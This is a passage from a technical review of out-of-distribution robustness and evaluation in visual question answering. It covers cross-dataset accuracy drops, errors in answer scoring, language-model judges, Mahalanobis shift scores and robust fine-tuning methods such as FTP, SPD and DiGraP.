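Leaving out the unshared answers makes little difference to the drop for the model trained on VQA v2. For the model trained on Visual Genome, which never learned to answer "yes" or "no", the drop shrinks from 39 points to 10, because those answers are correct for over a third of the VQA v2 questions. Part of this change comes from the lower score of the model it is compared with. Yes/no questions are the easiest for the model trained on VQA v2, and its accuracy on that dataset falls from 72.09% to 65.20% without them.

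An answer can also be on both lists but much rarer in one dataset. The team found that accuracy tended to fall most for such answers. For the generative ALBEF, the rank correlation between the difference in frequency and the fall in accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

### Correct answers marked wrong

To check the scoring, the team showed people a photograph, a question and a ViLBERT model's answer, but not the reference answers. Five people judged each answer, and it counted as correct if at least four accepted it. They judged 10,000 questions each from VQA v2, GQA and Visual Genome, and 1,440 from VizWiz. The models had often been right when the automatic score was zero:

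| Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are they wearing on their heads? | helmets | helmet |
| What is flying in the sky? | kites | kite |
| What kind of restaurant is this? | pizza | pizzeria |
| When was this photo taken? | daytime | winter |
| Which kind of device is on the table? | cell phone | laptop |

Better text processing could fix the first two. The last two are harder to fix because the question has more than one right answer and the annotator gave a different one.

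Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher when human judges scored the answers. The increase was usually larger for OOD results than for ID results, which makes sense because a model learns the preferred form of an answer from its training data. For example, an answer given as "on table" in Visual Genome would be "table" in VQA v2. The OOD models still did worse than the ID models, but by a smaller margin.

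The classification version of ViLBERT usually beat the generative version on the automatic score, but human judges rated the generative version higher on all four test sets. The generative version writes more varied answers, so string matching had penalized it more.

Human judges gave a lower score than the automatic rule in three cases, including the model trained and tested on VQA v2. For one picture, six of the ten original annotators had counted six animals, so "6" earned full credit, but four of the five new judges rejected it. Agrawal and colleagues blame such errors in the reference answers, but their own strict rule must also have contributed, because it counted an answer as wrong whenever the judges split three to two, even if three had accepted it. The judges split this way on 32% of the questions.

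The study offers less evidence about VizWiz, because the team left out its unanswerable questions and did not have people judge any model trained on it. The human scores therefore can't show how much of the VizWiz drop is due to scoring.

In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) collected human judgments of about 22,000 answers from four newer models, including BLIP-2 and PromptCap. Of these answers, 16.33% scored below 0.5 on the automatic metric even though at least four of five people accepted them. The opposite error, a high score for an answer that people rejected, occurred in only 1.72% of cases.

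Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by cause, sometimes assigning more than one cause to an answer. In 34.25% of them, the question had several good answers. In 27.75%, the model gave more or less detail than the annotators, and in 21% it used a synonym. Only 5.75% differed in word endings or formatting, which are the easiest differences to fix. In 8.25%, the researchers decided the human judges had been wrong.

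### Failures that remain

The models also made many real errors. Agrawal and colleagues examined randomly chosen failures by hand, focusing on the 30 answers that contributed most to each drop and occurred in both datasets.

Some failures seem to come from poor reasoning. A typical GQA question is "Are there both bison and zebras in the image?", whereas VQA v2 has simpler ones like "Is the TV turned on?" On GQA questions whose correct answer was "no", ViLBERT scored 24 points lower when trained on VQA v2 than when trained on GQA.

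Other errors follow the training priors. After training on VQA v2, ViLBERT often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions where the right answer was "1". After training on Visual Genome, it sometimes said that a bareheaded skateboarder was wearing a helmet.

Models trained on VizWiz carried over a more unusual prior, answering "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 35% of VQA v2 questions and 65% of those in Visual Genome, where every question should have an answer. These responses alone may explain much of ALBEF's 9.13% score on Visual Genome.

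The team thought the models had also overfitted to how questions were phrased, a problem they believed nobody had reported before. Questions about animals in GQA usually contain the word "animal", while Visual Genome has questions such as "Who is holding the Frisbee?", where the answer is "dog". On questions whose answer was "dog", ViLBERT trained on GQA was 47 points less accurate on Visual Genome than on GQA. After training on Visual Genome, the model answered "woman" when asked whether someone was right-handed or left-handed.

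These explanations are plausible but tentative. The photographs and the difficulty of the questions change along with the phrasing, so the 47 points don't measure the effect of phrasing alone. Isolating that effect would require rewording the same questions about the same photographs. The team also could not explain why the model trained on GQA did badly on simple color questions, even in GQA itself.

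### Pretraining, generative models and VQA-CP

Pretraining on captioned images helped in most out-of-distribution tests, but not always more than in in-distribution tests. With 4 million images, it raised accuracy by a median of 4.9 points for the generative ALBEF and 1.9 points for the classifier. Increasing this to 14 million images added only 0.6 and 0.1 points, respectively. Pretraining helped least on VizWiz, whose photographs look least like the captioned ones.

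Agrawal and colleagues conclude that generative models are usually more robust, but their detailed results support this for ALBEF and not for ViLBERT. On questions with shared answers, where a classifier's answer list is no handicap, the generative ALBEF scored higher than the classifier in 11 of 12 OOD combinations, while the generative ViLBERT scored lower than its classifier in 11 of 12. String matching probably accounts for part of this difference, since human judges preferred the generative ViLBERT. Pretraining may also have contributed, because ALBEF's answer-generating component started from pretrained weights, whereas the team pretrained only ViLBERT's encoder, which processes the image and question.

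On VQA-CP, which the team tested separately, pretraining raised accuracy without making the drop much smaller:

| Model | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF classifier, not pretrained | 64.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| ALBEF classifier, 14 million images | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| Generative ALBEF, not pretrained | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| Generative ALBEF, 14 million images | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |
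| CF-VQA | 63.5 | 53.6 | 9.9 |

CF-VQA is a debiasing method with no such pretraining. Agrawal and colleagues list its scores as 53.6% on VQA v2 and 63.5% on VQA-CP, which would be a gain, but they report a drop. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Counterfactual VQA* and reported 63.54% on VQA v2 and 53.55% on VQA-CP v2, so the two columns were swapped.

Agrawal and colleagues concluded from the small drop that a method designed for the specific bias helps more than pretraining. CF-VQA estimates how strongly the question alone favors each answer and subtracts this from the model's score. According to Niu and colleagues, it raised UpDn's accuracy on yes/no questions from 42.27% to 91.15%, but accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46.05% to 44.97%. Yes/no questions account for the whole gain, as they do for most of the gain from earlier debiasing methods, so the result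 is weak evidence that CF-VQA makes better use of the image.

Both models in the study are old and small by current standards. ALBEF, the larger, has 450 million parameters and was pretrained on about 15 million captions. The team thought that pretraining on billions of image-text pairs might make models more robust, as large-scale pretraining had done for text. Today's multimodal language models don't have the vocabulary ceiling, and the size of the drops in 2022 is a poor guide to theirs. The scoring problem is more serious for them because their answers are longer and more varied.

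### Language models as judges

Mañas and colleagues proposed using a language model to mark the answers. Their method, LAVE, prompts the model with eight solved examples, the question, the reference answers and the candidate answer. The model explains its judgment and then gives a rating r of 1, 2 or 3, which is converted to a score of (r − 1)/2. The prompt doesn't include the photograph, and adding a caption made little difference overall.

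The table compares three scoring methods' rankings of answers with people's rankings, using rank correlations multiplied by 100. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

| Answers from | Dataset | String matching | BERTScore | LAVE with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | VQA v2 | 71.54 | 50.61 | 74.25 |
| BLIP-2 | Visual Genome | 41.19 | 11.73 | 60.19 |
| BLIP-2 | OK-VQA | 48.65 | 38.62 | 61.47 |
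| BLIP, trained on Visual Genome | VQA v2 | 84.85 | 72.14 | 83.63 |
| All nine combinations tested | | 60.13 | 31.47 | 68.91 |

LAVE helped most on Visual Genome, where string matching has only one reference answer to compare against. On VQA v2 and OK-VQA, it did not help with answers from BLIP, an older model that made more mistakes. A language model sometimes accepts a wrong answer, which string matching seldom does. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

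Some papers still use soft accuracy. *OAD-Promoter* (2025) used it for VQA v2, OK-VQA and VQA-CP. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) also used it, and defended the choice with the 2015 objection that word similarity confuses "left" with "right". The low BERTScore correlations support that objection, but it doesn't apply to a language model that can tell the two words apart. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) adopted LAVE with Llama 3.3 as the judge because each question had only one reference answer.

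By 2026, judges that compare an answer with a reference agreed closely with people. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on answers that the official scoring had marked wrong. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used one on GQA and six other datasets in *Grounded or Guessing?*. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) covers medical images, and *VISTAQA* (2026) covers free-form answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

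| Study | Judge | Answers checked by people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | DeepSeek-Chat | 570 | 0.917 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 350 | 0.966 |
| *Adapt or Calibrate?* | GPT-5-mini | 200 | 0.930 |
| *VISTAQA* | GPT-5.4 | 250 | 0.864 |

In the *VISTAQA* sample, exact matching had a kappa of zero. Its F1 score was also zero, which means it accepted none of the correct answers. The samples and the human checks differ between papers, so the figures can't be used to rank the judges. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, for example, the human checker was one of the authors and not a medical expert.

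Ye and colleagues used their judge to find out how many official errors are real. They tested six models on six datasets, most of which require reading text in photographs, documents or charts. In one case, a model read "Air France" on a plane and got no credit because the reference was "Airfrance". On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, InternVL3 scored 84.3% officially. The judge accepted 47.7% of its errors, so the corrected score is

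84.3 + 0.477 × 15.7 ≈ 91.8%.

For the four open models, the correction on ST-VQA was between 7.5 and 10.8 points. On a set of machine-written questions about charts, where most answers are numbers, it was at most half a point. Equal scores on different datasets can therefore correspond to different proportions of correct answers. The ranking of the open models hardly changed, with one adjacent pair swapping places on each of two datasets.

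These corrections can only raise a score, because the judge checked only answers marked wrong. They also depend a little on the judge. A second language model accepted 33.7% of these answers, compared with 31.5% for the first, and the two disagreed on about one answer in ten. Automatic rules that normalized the answers and references recovered only 17.44% of the answers the first judge had accepted, so formatting differences don't explain most of the mismatch.

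Models judge answers much less reliably when they have no reference answer and must check the image themselves. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it. It tended to choose the more informative answer, and its agreement with people was 59 percentage points lower when they had preferred the less informative one.

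Misreading the image is only part of the reason. In one of their examples, the question asks for a park's name, which the image doesn't show. The judge preferred an answer with a made-up name, although the same model correctly answered that the name was not visible when asked directly. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that judges sometimes misread the image and sometimes read it correctly but did not base their judgment on it. Zou and colleagues improved performance by up to 9.8% by having the judge first correct the two answers against the image and then compare them with the corrected version.

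## Near and far shift for pretrained models (2025 onward)

The cross-dataset tests of 2022 compared models. Two later papers from the Georgia Institute of Technology, with mostly the same authors, keep the model fixed and compare ways of fine-tuning it. In *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) proposed the fine-tuning method DiGraP and tested it on ten VQA datasets. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) then made the same ten datasets into a benchmark in *FRAMES-VQA* and compared more methods on it.

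A pretrained model has learned from far more varied data than any VQA dataset contains. Fine-tuning it on one dataset could overwrite some of that learning and make it worse on other data, as often happens with image classifiers. The two papers test whether this also happens in VQA and which methods prevent it.

### Six near and three far test sets

The team fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google, on the VQA v2 training questions. They then tested it on the VQA v2 validation questions and on nine other datasets, which they divided into near and far OOD.

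| Dataset | Group | Difference from VQA v2 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV-VQA | Near | An object irrelevant to the question is missing from the photograph | 119,907 |
| CV-VQA | Near | A relevant object is missing, so the answer changes | 4,141 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Near | The same questions in other words | 162,020 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Near | Answer frequencies | 219,928 |
| VQA-CE | Near | Only questions for which simple shortcuts fail | 63,298 |
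| AdVQA | Near | Questions that fooled a model | 10,000 |
| TextVQA | Far | Questions about text in the photograph | 5,000 |
| VizWiz | Far | Photographs and questions from blind people | 3,173 |
| OK-VQA | Far | Questions that need outside knowledge | 5,046 |

The terms "near" and "far" come from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, where near OOD data look like the training data but differ in meaning, and far OOD data differ in both. Several of the near sets do not fit this definition. VQA-Rephrasings, for example, changes the wording of a question but keeps its meaning. In practice, Huang and colleagues sorted the datasets by origin. The near sets are variants of VQA v2, and the far sets are supposed to take both their images and their text from other sources.

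### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

PaliGemma joins an image encoder to a language model with two billion parameters and writes its answers as text. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (*PaliGemma*, 2024) pretrained it on a billion examples of tasks such as captioning photographs, reading text and locating objects. They excluded from this data the benchmarks they planned to test it on, including COCO captions and VQA v2, along with near-duplicates of the benchmark images. The model should therefore not have seen the COCO photographs before fine-tuning, which makes it a good choice for the experiment.

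Huang and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The middle column below gives results for training only the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into words. All scores use the simple formula min(n/3, 1), so they are slightly higher than official scores would be.

| Dataset | Zero-shot (%) | Final layer trained (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Gain from fine-tuning (points) |
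|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 54.42 | 78.24 | 86.29 | 31.87 |
| IV-VQA | 63.95 | 87.83 | 94.43 | 30.48 |
| CV-VQA | 44.72 | 63.87 | 69.36 | 24.64 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | 50.10 | 69.61 | 78.90 | 28.80 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 54.29 | 78.48 | 86.21 | 31.92 |
| VQA-CE | 30.68 | 61.66 | 71.73 | 41.05 |
| AdVQA | 30.46 | 42.90 | 49.82 | 19.36 |
| TextVQA | 14.86 | 29.61 | 42.08 | 27.22 |
| VizWiz | 16.84 | 18.80 | 22.92 | 6.08 |
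| OK-VQA | 28.60 | 42.27 | 48.30 | 19.70 |

Fine-tuning on VQA v2 raised accuracy on every dataset. The team suggests that VQA differs from image classification here because fine-tuning for VQA keeps the model's structure and training objective. Fine-tuning for image classification usually removes the text component and adds a new output layer.

WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, often helps image classifiers. With PaliGemma, it lowered accuracy on VQA v2 to 71.36% and did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all nine other datasets. PaliGemma scored only 54% before fine-tuning, so there was little to gain from moving back toward its original weights.

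### How much of the gain is learning to answer briefly

Beyer and colleagues designed the base model for fine-tuning, not for use as it is. In their view, fine-tuning mostly teaches the model which of its skills a task needs and what form and vocabulary the output should have, and the model can learn this from few examples. A zero-shot score of 54% therefore does not mean that the model misunderstood nearly half the questions.

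The effect of format is clearest with LLaVA-7B, a model trained to follow instructions and converse. It scored 3.27% on VQA v2 zero-shot and 72.49% after LoRA training on a tenth of the data. Training on so few examples is unlikely to have taught the model most of those answers, so many of its zero-shot answers must have been correct but marked wrong for their wording.

Training only PaliGemma's final layer gives a rough idea of how much performance can change without new visual skills, because it doesn't affect how earlier layers process the image. This training produced 23.82 of the 31.87 points gained on VQA v2, or about 75%, compared with 69% of the gain on OK-VQA, 64% on AdVQA and 32% on VizWiz. These shares reflect more than learning the answer format, because the final layer can also learn which answers are common and make better use of existing features.

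The team also fine-tuned PaliGemma on a tenth of GQA, whose answers are also short. This raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 54.42% to 64.97%, about a third of the gain from training on VQA v2 itself, so learning to give short answers probably doesn't explain most of that gain. When the team trained only the final layer on GQA, accuracy on VQA v2 was almost unchanged at 54.27%, and the average on the near sets fell from 45.70% to 39.64%. The final layer seems to learn patterns specific to one dataset's answers.

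Another experiment largely removes the effect of exact wording. In the earlier paper, Huang and colleagues asked PaliGemma "What is in the image?" about each picture in DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and paintings of 345 kinds of objects. They used a separate model to match each answer to the closest of the 345 names, so a synonym could still count as correct. Fine-tuning on the photographs alone raised accuracy on sketches from 39.00% to 70.65% and on paintings from 39.80% to 71.17%. Better spelling or shorter phrasing can't explain this gain, but some of it must come from learning what kind of answer to give, since "a drawing" is a reasonable answer for a sketch of a dog and would be matched to the wrong name.

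The VizWiz score rose least, by only six points. VQA v2 gives a model no practice in answering "unanswerable", so fine-tuning on it cannot teach the answer format used in VizWiz. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) lists scores between 72.5% and 76.7% for a 3B model fine-tuned on VizWiz. That is a newer version of the model, and its validation set may come from a later release, but neither is likely to account for 50 points. Training on VizWiz can therefore close most of the gap between 23% and 75%, partly by teaching the model when not to answer.

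### Measuring shift as a distance

Huang and colleagues also tried to measure how far each dataset is from VQA v2. They ran every example through a model and recorded its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the input. An embedding can represent the image alone, the question alone, or both together. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance of each test embedding from the center of the training embeddings:

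S(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where z is the test embedding, μ is the average training embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the training embeddings vary. A dataset's shift score is the average distance of its examples.

An ordinary distance treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as larger when the training data rarely vary in that direction. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. Then

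Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1].

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the center by ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are

√[(4 + 4 − 6.4)/0.36] ≈ 2.1 and √[(4 + 4 + 6.4)/0.36] ≈ 6.3.

The second point is three times as far away because its two numbers have opposite signs, while in the training data they usually rise and fall together.

Few training examples lie exactly at the center, so even training data have nonzero scores. With d numbers in each embedding, the average squared distance of training examples from the center is d. The scores for VQA v2's own validation questions are therefore the baseline for the other scores. The table gives the scores that Huang and colleagues calculated with the fine-tuned PaliGemma.

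| Dataset | Image | Question | Both together | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 27.84 | 38.70 | 34.81 | 86.29 |
| IV-VQA | 27.17 | 37.08 | 32.91 | 94.43 |
| CV-VQA | 28.67 | 28.70 | 29.55 | 69.36 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | 27.94 | 40.84 | 35.26 | 78.90 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 27.92 | 38.84 | 34.81 | 86.21 |
| VQA-CE | 27.91 | 40.19 | 37.10 | 71.73 |
| AdVQA | 27.66 | 40.68 | 34.97 | 49.82 |
| TextVQA | 28.93 | 47.10 | 45.72 | 42.08 |
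| VizWiz | 32.92 | 46.25 | 45.69 | 22.92 |
| OK-VQA | 27.98 | 48.20 | 40.91 | 48.30 |

Huang and colleagues report that accuracy falls as distance grows, with correlations of −0.63 for questions, −0.74 for images and −0.78 for both together. Calculating the correlations from the table's ten rows, including VQA v2, gives the same values.

Ten datasets are very few for estimating a correlation. Even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the question correlation would run from about −0.90 to 0. Removing VizWiz weakens the image correlation from −0.74 to −0.56, and removing CV-VQA strengthens the question correlation from −0.63 to −0.86. The image correlation also varies with the fine-tuning method, from −0.52 to −0.86 on the same datasets.

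The correlation of −0.78 comes almost entirely from the gap between the near and far groups. Among VQA v2 and the six near sets, it is −0.05. The distance therefore separates the three far sets from the rest but does not predict which near set will be hard. AdVQA has nearly the same joint score as VQA v2, 34.97 against 34.81, but its accuracy is 36 points lower. The embeddings evidently represent what a question is about better than how hard it is to answer.

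CV-VQA has a lower joint score than VQA v2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its small size or a fault in the data, but 4,141 examples should be enough for a stable average. A likelier reason is that its questions are unusually alike. Researchers built it by removing one instance of an object from each photograph, which changes the answer mainly when the question asks for a count. Because the joint score is an average distance from the center, it can be low for a dataset made up of one common kind of question, even if the dataset's mix of questions is very different from that of VQA v2.

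The team checked its scores with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two whole sets of embeddings. The order of the datasets was similar, with TextVQA and VizWiz again much further away than the others. But the team applied this check to only five of the nine test sets, and the four it left out include AdVQA and OK-VQA.

By Mahalanobis distance, the far sets differ from VQA v2 more in their questions than in their images. Among the most distant examples, 46% combined an unusual question with a familiar image, and only 10% combined an unusual image with a familiar question. The team's cutoffs probably contributed to this result, because a question counted as unusual at only 11 above the VQA v2 average for questions (a cutoff of 50), while an image had to be 17 above the average for images (a cutoff of 45).

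### Test questions in the training data

VQA-CP v2 has the same joint distance as VQA v2 and almost the same accuracy. The team trained on VQA v2 instead of the VQA-CP training split, so there was no shift to overcome, and the similar accuracy doesn't show that the model is robust. Even before fine-tuning, PaliGemma scored 54.29% on VQA-CP and 54.42% on VQA v2.

Many of the VQA-CP test questions should also have been in the training data. The VQA v2 training set supplies

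443,757 / (443,757 + 214,354) = 443,757 / 658,111 ≈ 67%

of the questions that VQA-CP redistributes. If its test set has about the same proportion, the model had trained on some 148,000 of the 219,928 test questions. The accuracy of 86.21% therefore reveals nothing about a change in answer priors, and it raises the average for near OOD data.

The score is surprisingly low, because models usually do better on questions they have trained on, and the team trained this one for ten epochs, or passes through the data. If accuracy on the unseen third of the questions equals the validation accuracy of 86.29%, accuracy on the other two thirds must be about 86.2%, so training on them gave no advantage. Perhaps LoRA adjusts too few weights for the model to memorize many answers, or perhaps the validation questions were also in the training data, so the model had seen both sets in full.

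Some other results fit the second explanation. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was about 30.5% on both VQA-CE, which consists of VQA v2 validation questions, and AdVQA, whose questions are new. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 41 points on VQA-CE and 19 on AdVQA. In a supplementary experiment, the team trained all of PaliGemma's weights on 10% of the VQA v2 "training and validation set". Accuracy rose to 95.80% on VQA v2 validation but averaged only 60.73% on the near sets. The most likely reason for this gap is that the training sample included the validation questions used for testing.

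This does not prove that the main experiment has the same problem. Huang and colleagues state that they trained on the training questions and used the validation questions only to select models. Scores could also have risen more on VQA-CE than on AdVQA because VQA-CE questions are closer in style to the training data and less often require counting or reading. Still, anyone using the benchmark should check the training files before treating a high score on the near sets as evidence of robustness.

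The other labels also need some correction. OK-VQA is far from VQA v2 only in its questions, although it is labelled far in both images and text. Its photographs come from COCO, as those of VQA v2 do, but in the earlier paper Huang and colleagues describe the two datasets' sources as completely different. In the team's own measurements, the image scores are nearly equal, at 27.98 for OK-VQA and 27.84 for VQA v2, while OK-VQA's question score is the highest of all. The earlier paper also cites a later version of the dataset, OK-VQA 2.0, while *FRAMES-VQA* cites the original. The two papers give identical scores, so one of the citations is probably wrong.

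The team says it used AdVQA's test split, but its 10,000 examples match the validation set. The dataset's download page, Adversarial VQA, has answers for these 10,000 questions but none for the 36,807 test questions. Hugging Face's *AdVQA* likewise lists 100,000 answers for the validation set and none for the test set. Researchers who score their own results therefore have to use the validation questions. The 3,173 VizWiz examples also match that dataset's original validation set. Scores on these sets are not directly comparable with official test results.

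### FTP, SPD and DiGraP

Most methods for robust fine-tuning try to keep the new weights close to the pretrained ones. FTP, short for Fast Trainable Projection, sets a maximum distance γ for each layer. If a layer moves further than that, FTP scales its change back to the limit:

θ̃ = θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ),

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ for the current ones. If a layer has moved a distance of 5 and its limit is 2, FTP keeps two fifths of the change. It learns the limits during training. Huang and colleagues used a setting in which the limits could grow but never shrink, the weakest restriction FTP allows.

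SPD, or Selective Projection Decay, restricts only some layers at each step. Let g be the gradient, so that training moves the weights in the direction −g. SPD calculates

c = −g · (θ − θ₀).

If c is positive, the next step continues in the direction the layer has already moved, and SPD leaves the layer alone. If c is negative, the step points back toward the pretrained weights, and SPD pulls the layer closer to them.

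DiGraP treats accuracy on the new task and closeness to the pretrained weights as two separate goals. It intervenes when a step that serves the first would harm the second. It then removes part of the gradient:

g′ = g − ω × [g · (θ − θ₀) / ‖θ − θ₀‖²] × (θ − θ₀).

The strength ω starts at 0, which means no restriction, and DiGraP adjusts it between 0 and 1 as training proceeds.

If a layer with two weights has moved by (2, 0) from its pretrained values and has a gradient of (−3, 1), then c = 6 and SPD does nothing. DiGraP changes the gradient because the next step would take the layer further from its pretrained values. With ω = 0.5, the gradient becomes (−3, 1) − 0.5 × (−3, 0) = (−1.5, 1), which halves the movement away from the pretrained values and leaves the change to the second weight as it was.

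| Method | VQA v2 (%) | Near average (%) | AdVQA (%) | TextVQA (%) | VizWiz (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.29 | 75.08 | 49.82 | 42.08 | 22.92 | 48.30 |
| FTP | 81.77 | 72.29 | 50.99 | 49.12 | 25.67 | 51.07 |
| SPD | 87.39 | 75.88 | 50.90 | 43.56 | 23.05 | 50.11 |
| DiGraP | 87.40 | 75.87 | 51.41 | 44.12 | 22.98 | 49.20 |

SPD and DiGraP intervene in opposite situations. Their averages over the nine OOD sets are almost equal, at 63.55% and 63.50%, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either rule.

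Huang and colleagues conclude that SPD is best on VQA v2, near OOD data and overall, while FTP is best on far OOD data. They think FTP underfits VQA v2 because it restricts the weights more strongly. SPD's overall lead of 1.37 points over FTP comes entirely from the five sets that reuse VQA v2 questions. On AdVQA, TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA, whose questions are new, FTP averages 44.2%, SPD 41.9% and ordinary fine-tuning 40.8%. If the model had memorized some of the reused questions, a method that limits memorization would score lower on them without being less robust. Over half of FTP's lead on the three far sets comes from TextVQA, so FTP may mainly preserve PaliGemma's pretrained ability to read text.

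FTP's advantage does not hold in every setting. With LLaVA, its far OOD average was 26.21%, below SPD's 29.98% and ordinary fine-tuning's 28.67%. When the team trained all of PaliGemma's weights, FTP scored 32.55% and SPD 32.46%, both about six points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning. After training on GQA, FTP again led on VQA v2, by about a point.

The team looked for an explanation in the models' attention, which determines how much each part of the input draws on the others. For each word of the question, they divided its attention to the question by its attention to the image. After ordinary fine-tuning, this ratio averaged 1.90 for examples close to VQA v2 and 1.42 for distant ones. About 34% of the attention therefore went to the image for close examples and about 41% for distant ones, so the model relied somewhat more on the image when the example was unfamiliar.

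FTP had the highest ratio of the fine-tuning methods (2.72), and the team suggests that having the words of a question attend mostly to each other may help. The evidence for this is weak, because LP-FT, which trains the final layer first and then the rest, had the next-highest ratio (2.39) but a far OOD average of 31.23%, below ordinary fine-tuning's 37.77%.

### Defining OOD when the training data are unknown

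Researchers know roughly what data PaliGemma was trained on before fine-tuning, which is unusual. COCO has long been part of pretraining. Among the models that Sheng and colleagues tested in 2021, VisualBERT, ViLT, UNITER and VILLA had all been trained on COCO captions. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) name COCO as one of the datasets that current vision-language models often use. They also note that the developers of most leading models release at most the weights, so outsiders can't compare a test set with the training data.

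VQA v2, OK-VQA and AdVQA all use COCO photographs, which a model may have seen in training with a caption, with a VQA question, or with the exact test question. Each kind of exposure would help to a different degree, and test accuracy does not distinguish them. VizWiz photographs come from a different source, but the dataset's training and validation answers are also public, so a developer could train on them. Without documentation of the training data, a score on any of these datasets is "zero-shot" only in the sense that the person running the test did no further training.

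Lin and colleagues call an object in a photograph OOD if it has little to do with the main subject or looks unlike a typical example of its kind. A handbag at the edge of a street scene would qualify, even though handbags are common. They reason that models learn mostly from captions, which describe the main subject and seldom mention such objects. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing which photographs a model has seen.

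To find these objects automatically, they use the pointwise mutual information between an image x and a description c:

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))] = log [p(c | x) / p(c)].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the image raises the probability of the description. Suppose "handbag" fits 2% of all images. If a photograph with a prominent handbag raises the probability to 40%, the PMI is log 20 ≈ 3.0. If a barely visible handbag raises it only to 4%, the PMI is log 2 ≈ 0.7.

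These probabilities are unknown, so Lin and colleagues estimate them with CLIP and BLIP-2, two models trained to match images with text. They show that the matching score of an ideally trained model would be

S(x, c) = τ × PMI(x, c) + b(x),

where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. An object counts as OOD for a scoring model if its score is below a fixed threshold or if some other category gets a higher score. If both models agree, the example is hard; if only one flags it, the example is simple. People then check a sample. The finished benchmark has about 40,000 yes/no examples, 18,000 of them hard, with photographs from COCO's 2017 validation set, which AdVQA's validation questions also use, and from collections that include street scenes for autonomous driving.

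Comparing categories within one image is well founded, because b(x) is the same for every description of that image. Using a fixed threshold across images is less well founded, because b(x) can differ between them, and an object may fall below the threshold because of its photograph's b(x).

For each object, the researchers ask both whether it is present in the image and whether it is absent, so a model can't gain by always answering "yes". They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen2-VL. Most were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard examples than on ordinary ones. Several mainly missed objects that were present. Their recall, the share of present objects that a model detects, fell from around 90% by between 26% and 43%.

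These are real weaknesses, particularly for a system that has to notice pedestrians, but they may not result from a gap in the training data. Small or partly hidden objects are hard to see however often a model has encountered them. The examples are also ones that CLIP or BLIP-2 did badly on, so models with similar image encoders will probably do badly on them too, as retrained copies of the model in the loop did on AdVQA.

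For open models, Lin and colleagues estimated how often image-object pairs selected by the same rules matched pairs in the training data, and reported negligible overlap for 49 of 50 models. For closed models, they rely on the drop in accuracy as evidence that the examples are unfamiliar. The drop was about as large as for open models, which shows that the same examples are hard for both, but they could be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

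A prompting experiment suggests that unfamiliarity is at most part of the problem. When Lin and colleagues asked Gemini and two versions of InternVL to analyze the image step by step, accuracy rose by about 10% on the hard examples and fell by 2% to 3% on the simple ones. The prompt added no knowledge of handbags or pedestrians, so in some cases the models must have been able to recognize the object but failed to when they answered directly.
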